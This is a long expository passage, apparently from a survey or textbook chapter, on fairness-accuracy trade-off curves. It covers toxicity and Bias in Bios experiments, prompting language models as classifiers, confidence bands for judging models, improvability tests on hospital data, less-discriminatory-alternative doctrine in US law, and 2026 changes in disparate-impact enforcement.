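The same group applied this idea in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), with 960 models for skin lesions and glaucoma. They treat a score as a sum of contributions from many features. If one feature raises women's average score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the average gap is zero even though the model treats the groups very differently internally. They added a penalty on each feature's difference between groups to three existing EO penalties. The area covered by the curve grew by 1.5%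 to 10.6% in all six comparisons on held-out images.

Some of that gain may come from the combined methods having more settings to try. Each original method had five values of λ, while each combined method had two penalties with five values each, for 25 settings in total. More settings mean more chances of a lucky point, and the researchers picked the best points on the same test images they used to measure the area. Their confidence intervals do not remove this advantage, because every resample also compares 25 settings with five.

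### Toxic comments and short biographies

Most work on text uses one of two tasks. The first is detecting toxic comments, where the groups are defined by whom the comment mentions. The second is predicting a person's occupation from a short online biography in the Bias in Bios dataset, where the groups are men and women.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, traced trade-off curves with a small language model. A user of their method, CPT, sets a target ratio between the fairness loss and the prediction loss instead of a penalty weight. Training first lowers whichever loss is too high for that ratio, then lowers both while staying close to it. Because a small batch of text may leave out some groups entirely, CPT averages the fairness signal over many batches. To reduce noise, it also ignores the network's smallest parameters when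 choosing an update direction.

The table shows CPT's results on new text, averaged over four runs. The toxicity data come from Jigsaw and are grouped by race, and the biographies cover five medical occupations. The EO measure sums each group's distance from the overall true and false positive rates, so it is not on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Requested ratio, fairness loss to prediction loss | Toxicity: accuracy | Toxicity: EO measure | Occupation: accuracy | Occupation: EO measure |
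|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 73.2% | 7.86 | 88.0% | 7.85 |
| 3 : 2 | 72.5% | 5.28 | 87.0% | 7.75 |
| 1 : 1 | 72.1% | 3.47 | 85.3% | 7.84 |
| 2 : 3 | 71.4% | 2.81 | 83.4% | 7.47 |
| 1 : 2 | 70.8% | 2.58 | 81.0% | 6.95 |
| 1 : 3 | 69.8% | 2.55 | 75.8% | 4.25 |

On toxicity, giving up the first point of accuracy removes more than half of the violation, while giving up the last point removes almost nothing. This is the familiar shape for a population with many borderline cases. On occupations, the violation hardly changes until accuracy has fallen by 7 points.

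The occupation curve reflects the limits of CPT more than the best trade-off achievable on the biographies. In the same experiment, a rival method, PMTL, reached an accuracy of 90.2% with an EO measure of 6.94, which beats all but the last of CPT's six points on both measures. Du and colleagues show that CPT follows the requested ratio more closely than its rivals, but a model can match a ratio exactly and still be far from the frontier.

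If we pool all the methods and keep only the unbeaten points, the occupation curve has a sharp bend. Accuracy falls only from 91.1% to 90.3% as the EO measure falls from 7.55 to 6.86, but at the next point, where the measure is 6.53, accuracy is 81.0%. We don't know whether the true frontier bends like this or the methods failed to find good models beyond the bend.

The pooled toxicity curve is gentler, and the plain weighted sum of losses does well on it. But at the highest fairness weight, the weighted sum produced a model with only 50.8% accuracy, and no intermediate weight filled the gap between it and the other models. One would expect such a gap where the curve has a dent or a straight stretch.

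### Language models that classify by prompt

Instead of training a classifier, a developer can now ask a large language model whether a comment is toxic. The developer then has no loss function, and so no obvious place for λ. How much of a curve the developer can trace depends on what the model outputs.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses both kinds of answer. For toxicity, the prompt asks an open model for its confidence in percent, so a developer could get a series of points by moving a threshold. If the model mostly gives round numbers, there will be few distinct scores and the curve will have steps, like the curve for the bank with four scores. For occupations, the prompt allows only the name of one occupation. This gives a single point, and a developer can adjust only the wording of the prompt.

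Some developers put the fairness goal into the prompt, for example by telling the model to treat groups equally. According to *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025), the effects are inconsistent and depend on the phrasing. No wording corresponds to "twice as much weight on fairness", so a developer whose prompt misses the fairness target can only try another prompt.

Xian and colleagues make the trade-off adjustable again by using the language model only as a source of features. The result behind the group-blind thresholds is that the best fair rule needs only the probability of each label and the probability of each group given the input, so they prompt the model for both. For a census record, they ask in one prompt whether the person earns over $50,000, and in others what the person's race would be if they did or did not. The model's probabilities for the possible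 answers form a short list of features. The researchers correct these with a logistic regression fitted to known labels and groups, then use a standard fairness method to train a small classifier on them.

Here λ is the penalty weight or the permitted gap of the small classifier. The language model never changes, so a developer can compute a whole curve from one set of answers. The paper tests the method with GPT-4o and three open models on three tabular and two text datasets, and reports strong trade-offs throughout. With little training data, the method beat classifiers trained on the raw table or on the language model's internal representation. The models are now old, but the method works with any model whose probabilities are available. For GPT-4o, only the probabilities of the 20 most likely answers were available, but Bias in Bios has 28 occupations, so the researchers assigned a very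 low value to the rest.

The curve is the best achievable with those features, not with the text itself. If a language model guesses people's race badly, or the prompt leaves out something relevant, a better set of questions could lower the curve.

Other developers choose among finished models. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, give each candidate, which may be a language model, an ordinary classifier or a human expert, the value

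accuracy − λ · gap − cost of asking it

and look for the highest. They learn the values on the job. Each new case goes to one candidate, and candidates that seem good or are still uncertain get more cases. The DP gap needs no outcomes, so its estimate improves immediately, while the accuracy estimate has to wait until the true labels arrive. Small groups slow the learning, because part of their bound on the loss grows with one over the square root of the smallest group's share. That part is 2.5 times as large for a group that makes up 4% of cases as for one that makes up 25%.

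Here λ only selects among the candidates, so a company with ten can reach at most ten points. Because Kher and colleagues use a weighted sum, no value of λ will select a candidate in a non-convex part of the frontier.

| Approach | What plays the part of λ | How much of a curve it traces |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a fairness loss | Penalty weight or requested ratio | One point per training run |
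| Prompt that returns only a label | Nothing | One point per prompt |
| Prompt that returns a confidence | Threshold | A curve for that model's scores, in steps if few values occur |
| Small classifier on prompted probabilities | Penalty weight or permitted gap | A whole curve for those features |
| Choosing among finished models | Weight on the gap | At most one point per model, without the dents |

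### Tables, images and text compared

The wider evidence doesn't support a general link between the type of data and the shape of the curve. In the four-dataset experiment by Taufiq and colleagues, curves were gradual for tables, steep for images and almost flat for text. Their steep curve on CelebA was for smiling under DP, whereas for high cheekbones under EOP, Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated a loss of about 20 points. FairFace, another dataset of faces, showed no trade-off. The almost flat curve on Jigsaw was for groups by gender. Du and colleagues used groups by race and a different model, and some violation remained after a 3-point loss of accuracy. Cruz and Hardt's five census tasks differed just as much from one another.

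Differences in base rates could explain some of these contrasts. The racial groups in FairFace have nearly the same share of women. The Washington census table covers ages 1 to 96, and hardly any small children or people in their nineties have jobs. A table with the same base rates as FairFace might produce a similar curve.

The labels also differ from those in census data, where respondents state an income. Annotators judge whether someone has high cheekbones or whether a comment is toxic, and they may apply different standards to different groups. If they do, the curve would resemble the employer's curve on managers' ratings, where a classifier could match the recorded labels without being right. When a dataset keeps only one opinion per item, it is also hard to tell how many cases are close calls.

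The shape of the curve is more reliable when the sample is larger. A bend is probably real if it is measured on 1.6 million census records, but probably not if a group has only 60 positive cases.

The better-supported differences are in how developers trace the curve. When a model is too simple to fit its training data, the gap on that data is a reasonable estimate of the gap on new people. For image networks that fit their training data, it is a poor estimate under EOP and EO, and developers need held-out records to correct it. Large text models may have the same problem, though none of these text studies isolates it. Tables often record each person's group, which makes it easy to apply separate thresholds. With photographs and comments, developers usually have to infer the group or do without it.

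To find out whether the kind of data itself matters, researchers would have to keep the people, labels and groups the same and change only the input. A hospital could do this by predicting the same diagnosis for the same patients separately from X-rays, doctors' notes and a table of test results.

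## Judging a model against the curve

Once a bank has a confidence band around its frontier, it can use the band to judge other models. Suppose a vendor offers the bank a credit model. The bank would take four steps:

1. Choose the accuracy measure, the fairness violation and the model class before looking at any results. The class should contain every kind of model that the bank could lawfully use, and no others.
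2. Train models from that class and compute the band from calibration data.
3. Measure the vendor's model on records that the vendor did not train on, and compute confidence limits for its accuracy and its violation.
4. Compare those limits with the band.

The bank with 20,000 calibration cases has already taken the second step and is 95% confident that an accuracy of 0.790 can be achieved with a DP gap of no more than 0.147. On the same cases, the vendor's model has a measured accuracy of 0.78 and a measured gap of 0.20. With the same margins as before, 0.010 and 0.047, its true accuracy is at most 0.790 and its true gap at least 0.153. Even at these limits the gap exceeds 0.147, so the bank can conclude that the model's gap is wider than necessary. It can be at least 90% confident of this, rather than 95%, because the band and the limits on the vendor's model can each be wrong in 5% of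 samples.

If the measured gap had been 0.18, the best case would have been 0.133. The measured point would still have been above the band, but the bank could not have ruled out sampling error as the reason.

### The three regions

Taufiq and colleagues divide the plot into the region above the band, the band itself and the region below it.

They call a model above the band "sub-optimal" because some other model in the class very probably has at least the same accuracy and a smaller violation. The bank can identify such a model, because it got its upper limit by measuring one of its own models.

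A model inside the band is labelled "permissible". Sampling error could explain any apparent shortfall, so the data do not show that a better model exists. The model may still be suboptimal, especially if the band is wide.

The region below the band is "unlikely" to contain any model. No model in the class can truly beat the frontier, so if a point falls there, either the model scored well by chance, it belongs to a different class, or the lower limit is too high because the bank's reference model was further from the frontier than the bank had guessed. In the last case, the bank should use the new model to correct its estimate of the suboptimality gap, Δ(h).

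"Permissible" is a statistical label with no legal or moral meaning. With 1,000 calibration cases, the bank's upper limit at an accuracy of 0.757 was a gap of 0.309, so a model with that accuracy and a gap of 0.30 would be permissible. With 20,000 cases, the same model would not be. A bank could therefore make a model permissible by testing it on fewer people, which no sensible standard of fair treatment would allow.

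### An audit of seven methods

Taufiq and colleagues used their bands to test seven other ways of producing fair models, across all four datasets and all three criteria. The table shows the share of models above the band. The first results column uses each model's measured accuracy and violation, and the second uses its best case, as in the vendor example.

| Method | Measured point above the band | Best case above the band |
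|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 20% |
| Adjusting a trained model's outputs (RTO) | 35% | 23% |
| Penalty with a log-sigmoid stand-in | 33% | 25% |
| Reductions | 21% | 18% |
| Penalty with a linear stand-in | 14% | 11% |
| KDE-fair | 3% | 0% |
| Separate networks with YOTO's penalty | 2% | 2% |

Adversarial training is the two-network method that Zhao and Gordon used on Adult. KDE-fair trains with a smoothed estimate of each group's approval rate. Its 3% is small enough to be due to chance, and none of its models remains above the band in the stricter comparison.

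They describe the two sets of results as similar. That description fits reductions but not adversarial training, whose share falls by more than half and which is no longer the worst method. The stricter comparison should also leave fewer models below the band, but for the linear stand-in that share rises from 1% to 8%, so the columns must also differ in some other way. They probably use different kinds of interval.

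The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With bootstrap intervals, 91% of the adversarial models were above the band for DP on Adult, but none were for EO on COMPAS. For reductions, the shares were 87% and 30%. This may be partly because COMPAS has about an eighth as many calibration records as Adult, which makes sampling margins nearly three times as wide. A method can look better simply because its faults are harder to detect with less data. The shares also depend on which penalty weights the researchers tried, since a method may do badly only at extreme settings. The audit is good evidence that many individual models could be fairer without losing accuracy, but weaker evidence about which method a developer should choose.

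### Testing one model without drawing the curve

A hospital that wants to know whether its own algorithm can be improved doesn't need the whole curve. It needs one better algorithm, and evidence that the improvement is not luck. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, provide a test for this:

1. Split the records at random into a training part and a test part.
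2. Use the training part to find a candidate algorithm, by any method.
3. On the test part, check three conditions: the candidate is more accurate for the first group, more accurate for the second group, and has a smaller disparity between them. Compute a p-value for each condition, which is the chance of so favourable a result if the condition were false, and keep the largest of the three.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median of the p-values. Conclude that the existing algorithm can be improved if the median is below 0.025.

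Testing two models on the same people measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely than testing each on a separate sample. If two models with accuracies near 0.80 disagree about 5% of 20,000 applicants, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.16 percentage points. With a separate sample of 20,000 for each model, it would be 0.40 points.

The repeated splits guard against manipulation. An analyst who wanted to discredit an algorithm could keep splitting the data until one split gave a p-value below 0.05. If the splits were independent, 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time even when no improvement existed. Real splits share records, so the chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The median p-value is harder to manipulate because it is low only if about half the splits give low p-values. The cut-off for the median is 0.025 because, if there is no improvement,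 at most 2.5% of splits on average give a p-value below 0.025, so half or more of them do so in at most 5% of samples.

An analyst can also test for improvements of a given size, such as a disparity at least 30% smaller, and can consider only algorithms that meet practical constraints. In Auerbach and colleagues' application, for example, the hospital had room in a care programme for only 3% of its patients.

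Auerbach and colleagues used the same hospital records as Liang and colleagues. The hospital's commercial algorithm gave each patient a risk score and automatically enrolled the top 3% in a programme for the sickest people. Auerbach and colleagues therefore measured accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the enrolled patients had in the following year. The disparity was the difference in this number between enrolled Black and White patients, so it is a count of illnesses rather than a violation between 0 and 1.

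Three kinds of candidate gave nearly identical results. The table shows averages over the seven splits for one of them, a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

| Chronic illnesses per enrolled patient | Hospital's algorithm | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| White patients | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Disparity | 1.4 | 0.25 |

Under the hospital's algorithm, the Black patients who got a place were sicker than the White patients who did. The candidate enrolled sicker patients from both groups and removed most of the disparity. The median p-value was 0.0001. The test also supported reducing the disparity by up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group. It supported improving accuracy for both groups by only up to 9% without widening the disparity.

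The improvement came from changing what the algorithm predicted, not from a fairness constraint. The hospital's algorithm predicted healthcare costs, whereas the candidates predicted illnesses, which Auerbach and colleagues also used to evaluate both. When they redefined accuracy as the healthcare costs of the enrolled patients, they no longer found an improvement. The result therefore depends on whether the hospital's legitimate goal is to find patients who are sick or patients with high healthcare costs, which no statistical test can decide.

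Failing to find an improvement is also ambiguous. The algorithm may be optimal, the sample may be too small, or the search may have missed a better candidate. The bank has the same problem with its lower limit, which depends on a guess about models that nobody has trained.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

In US law, the question of whether someone could have used a fairer model that works as well arises in disparate-impact cases. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe the three steps of such a case in employment:

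1. The person suing shows that a neutral practice affects a protected group disproportionately, usually with statistics such as selection rates.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The person suing shows that the employer could have met the same need with a *less discriminatory alternative*, which it could have found without undue hardship.

On a plot of performance against the fairness violation, the first step establishes the contested model's violation and the second establishes its performance. The third step is to determine whether another model performs as well with a smaller violation. If the contested model is on the frontier, no such model exists in the class. If it is above the frontier, one does, and the suboptimality gap Δ(h) is the largest available reduction in the violation.

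Courts differ on whether the size of the reduction matters. Auerbach and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found six federal appeals courts endorsed considering practical significance in employment cases and three opposed it. A test for improvements of a stated size can be used under either approach.

Wilms and Heitz argue that a frontier over a restricted model class cannot resolve whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. They are right about a model that lies on such a frontier, because a better one may exist outside the class. But if the model lies above the frontier, some model in the class is better, which is enough to show that an alternative exists. Their own frontier covers all possible rules, including separate thresholds for each group, which US employers may not use on job-related tests, and rules that nobody could find with reasonable effort. A model's distance from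 that frontier therefore doesn't show that its owner had a lawful and practical alternative.

The search may also be hard. Cen and colleagues cite a proof by Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas that finding the *least* discriminatory alternative is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A claimant needs to find only a *less* discriminatory alternative, but usually has less computing power than the employer and no access to its data or model. Developers protect these as trade secrets.

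### Extrapolating from small models

Cen and colleagues propose a way around this problem. The claimant would train only small models, fit a formula to their trade-off curve, and use the formula to predict the curve for models as large as the employer's. The employer would have to disclose the size of its model, the amount of training data, and small samples of its training and test data.

They measure performance by cross-entropy, where lower is better, and fairness by the difference δ between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Rearranged, their bound on the lowest loss at each gap is

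loss(δ) ≤ B − c·[c′·log(1 − v) + (1 − c′)·log v] + (c/2)·[c′·v/(1 − v) + (1 − c′)·(1 − v)/v]

with v = c″ − δ, plus a small remainder. In the derivation, c″ corresponds to the average prediction for the favoured group, so v is the average for the other group. The share of that other group in the population is c, and c′ is the share of negative labels within it. The first bracket gives the loss from predicting v for everyone in the group, and the second allows for predictions that vary around v.

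Only B depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training records D:

B = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄

This form comes from earlier research on how the loss of large models falls as they grow. Including c, c′ and c″, there are seven constants to estimate, so Cen and colleagues say a claimant could train as few as seven small models. But seven points would leave no way to check the fit. In their own experiments, they tried 100 penalty weights, with three runs each.

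The formula assumes that a larger model shifts the whole curve down without changing its shape, which need not be true. In Dataset A, with no fairness requirement, the crude model whose output showed only whether a score was above 1/2 was as accurate as the best model. At parity it lost five times as much accuracy, so no constant shift turns one curve into the other. That example uses accuracy rather than cross-entropy, but a small model that cannot identify borderline cases could distort the predicted curve in a similar way.

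The derivation also assumes that the features are independent of the group, that belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers everyone's log-odds of a positive label by the same amount, and that the best models at every gap are equally far from perfect. Two groups can have the same average prediction but very different approval rates.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data, with 10,000 records and 20 features, though they relaxed one assumption by letting the group depend on the features. The fitted curves followed the measured ones well when the researchers varied the size of the model, but they did not vary the amount of data. Many different sets of constants fitted about equally well. In one simulation the disadvantaged group made up a fifth of the population, so the derivation implies a c of 0.2, but the fitted value was 0.018.

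They describe the method as conservative, because the formula is an upper limit on the lowest possible loss and any curve measured from trained models lies above the true one. The method is no longer conservative once a claimant estimates the constants from data, because the fitted curve can lie above or below the true one. They even suggest choosing a fit that lies entirely below the measured points, which would make the employer's model look further from the frontier. They give no confidence interval for the predicted curve.

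The method is still too uncertain to prove that an alternative exists. It could more plausibly help a claimant persuade a judge to order access to the employer's model and data, a use that Cen and colleagues suggest.

### US enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing the cases in which this evidence would matter. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission, like other federal agencies, had ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims.

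The change is greatest in lending. Cen and colleagues note that in 2023 the CFPB expected lenders to search their credit-scoring models for less discriminatory alternatives even when nobody had sued them. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the CFPB has since removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The report is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in a suit challenging the removal.

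The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed that suit on October 29, 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second challenge to the changes, so the fair lending rules could change again.

A law stays in effect even if an agency decides not to enforce it. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, both individuals and the government can sue. Other legal systems have similar tests. Cen and colleagues cite EU discrimination law, which requires a respondent to show that there was no practicable alternative, and a Canadian test of whether an employer accommodated the affected group to the point of undue hardship.

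### How comparisons mislead

Even a well-estimated curve can lead to the wrong verdict on a model if the curve is for a different model class. For example, a bank might compare a group-blind logistic regression with the curve for group-specific thresholds on a more powerful model. The gap between them combines the effects of the legal restriction on using group membership, the type of model and the training, but only poor training is a fault in the regression itself. The bank should first draw the curve for group-blind logistic regressions, then decide separately whether it could use a larger class.

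Using the same test data to choose a model and to evaluate it can make the model look better than it is. Suppose a claimant tries 100 alternatives to an employer's model, all with the same true accuracy and gap as the original. About 50 of them will appear at least as accurate by chance. If the measured differences in the gap are independent and have a standard error of 0.02, the fairest-looking of those 50 will seem to narrow the gap by about 0.045. An employer can make the same mistake when it chooses its own model. The test by Auerbach and colleagues prevents this by splitting the sample, so that one part is used to choose the model and the other to evaluate it.

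Summary numbers such as the area under a curve can hide important differences between methods. The two methods below have straight trade-off curves with the same average gap, and therefore the same area.

| Required accuracy | Gap, method P | Gap, method Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 0.76 | 0.056 | 0.104 |
| 0.79 | 0.164 | 0.116 |
| 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| Average from 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

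A lender who needs an accuracy of 0.79 should use Q, while one who can accept 0.76 should use P. Overall accuracy can hide a loss for one group, so the test by Auerbach and colleagues requires an improvement for each group.

Finally, a real improvement may not hold in another place or period. The chest X-ray models that were fairest in Boston were sometimes among the less fair elsewhere. Cen and colleagues report that Laufer and colleagues make the same point about the law, where an alternative may be less discriminatory only on the data used to find it. Fresh records from the same source can rule out luck in the original sample, but not a change in the population. To check for such a change, a court or an auditor would need records from the place and period in which the employer would have used the alternative.

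### Choosing a point on the curve

A developer who has avoided these errors and reached the frontier still has to choose a point on it. The curve shows how much accuracy the developer would lose at each point by making the model fairer, but not how much loss should be accepted.

Suppose a lender would give up up to κ points of accuracy to narrow the DP gap by one point. In Dataset A, where many applicants are borderline, this lender's best gap is 0.25 − 2.5κ, or zero once κ reaches 0.1. In Dataset B, where every score is 0.1 or 0.9, narrowing the gap by one point lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, so the lender narrows it only if κ is above 0.4.

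| κ | Gap chosen in Dataset A | Gap chosen in Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 0.10 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With κ at 0.1, the same lender with the same values would choose full parity on one dataset and no reduction in the gap on the other. Someone who believes that applicants have a right to equal treatment may reject this way of choosing and set a fixed limit on the gap instead.

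Fallah and colleagues describe the choice as how much weight to give each group's errors. If one group makes up 90% of the population, a planner who counts every person equally gives that group's error rate a weight of 0.9. A planner who does not want the larger group to outweigh the smaller one might give each a weight of 0.5. The two weightings lead to different models on the frontier, and neither is a mistake. Wilms and Heitz add that the choice of fairness measure is also partly philosophical, because a decision-maker usually cannot satisfy most of the criteria at once.

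Unless the curve has a true corner, the point where it bends most sharply depends on the scales of the axes, so stretching the fairness axis moves it. Some developers may choose this point because it appears to come from the data alone, but choosing it also puts a relative value on accuracy and fairness that no one has defended.

The legal test leaves much of the choice to the employer or lender, because an alternative has to perform about as well as the contested model. A lender in Dataset A could defend its most accurate rule, which has a DP gap of 0.25, by arguing that no equally accurate rule has a smaller gap. But lowering accuracy from 0.7125 to 0.709 would halve the gap, so the outcome would depend on whether the court considered those two accuracies comparable.
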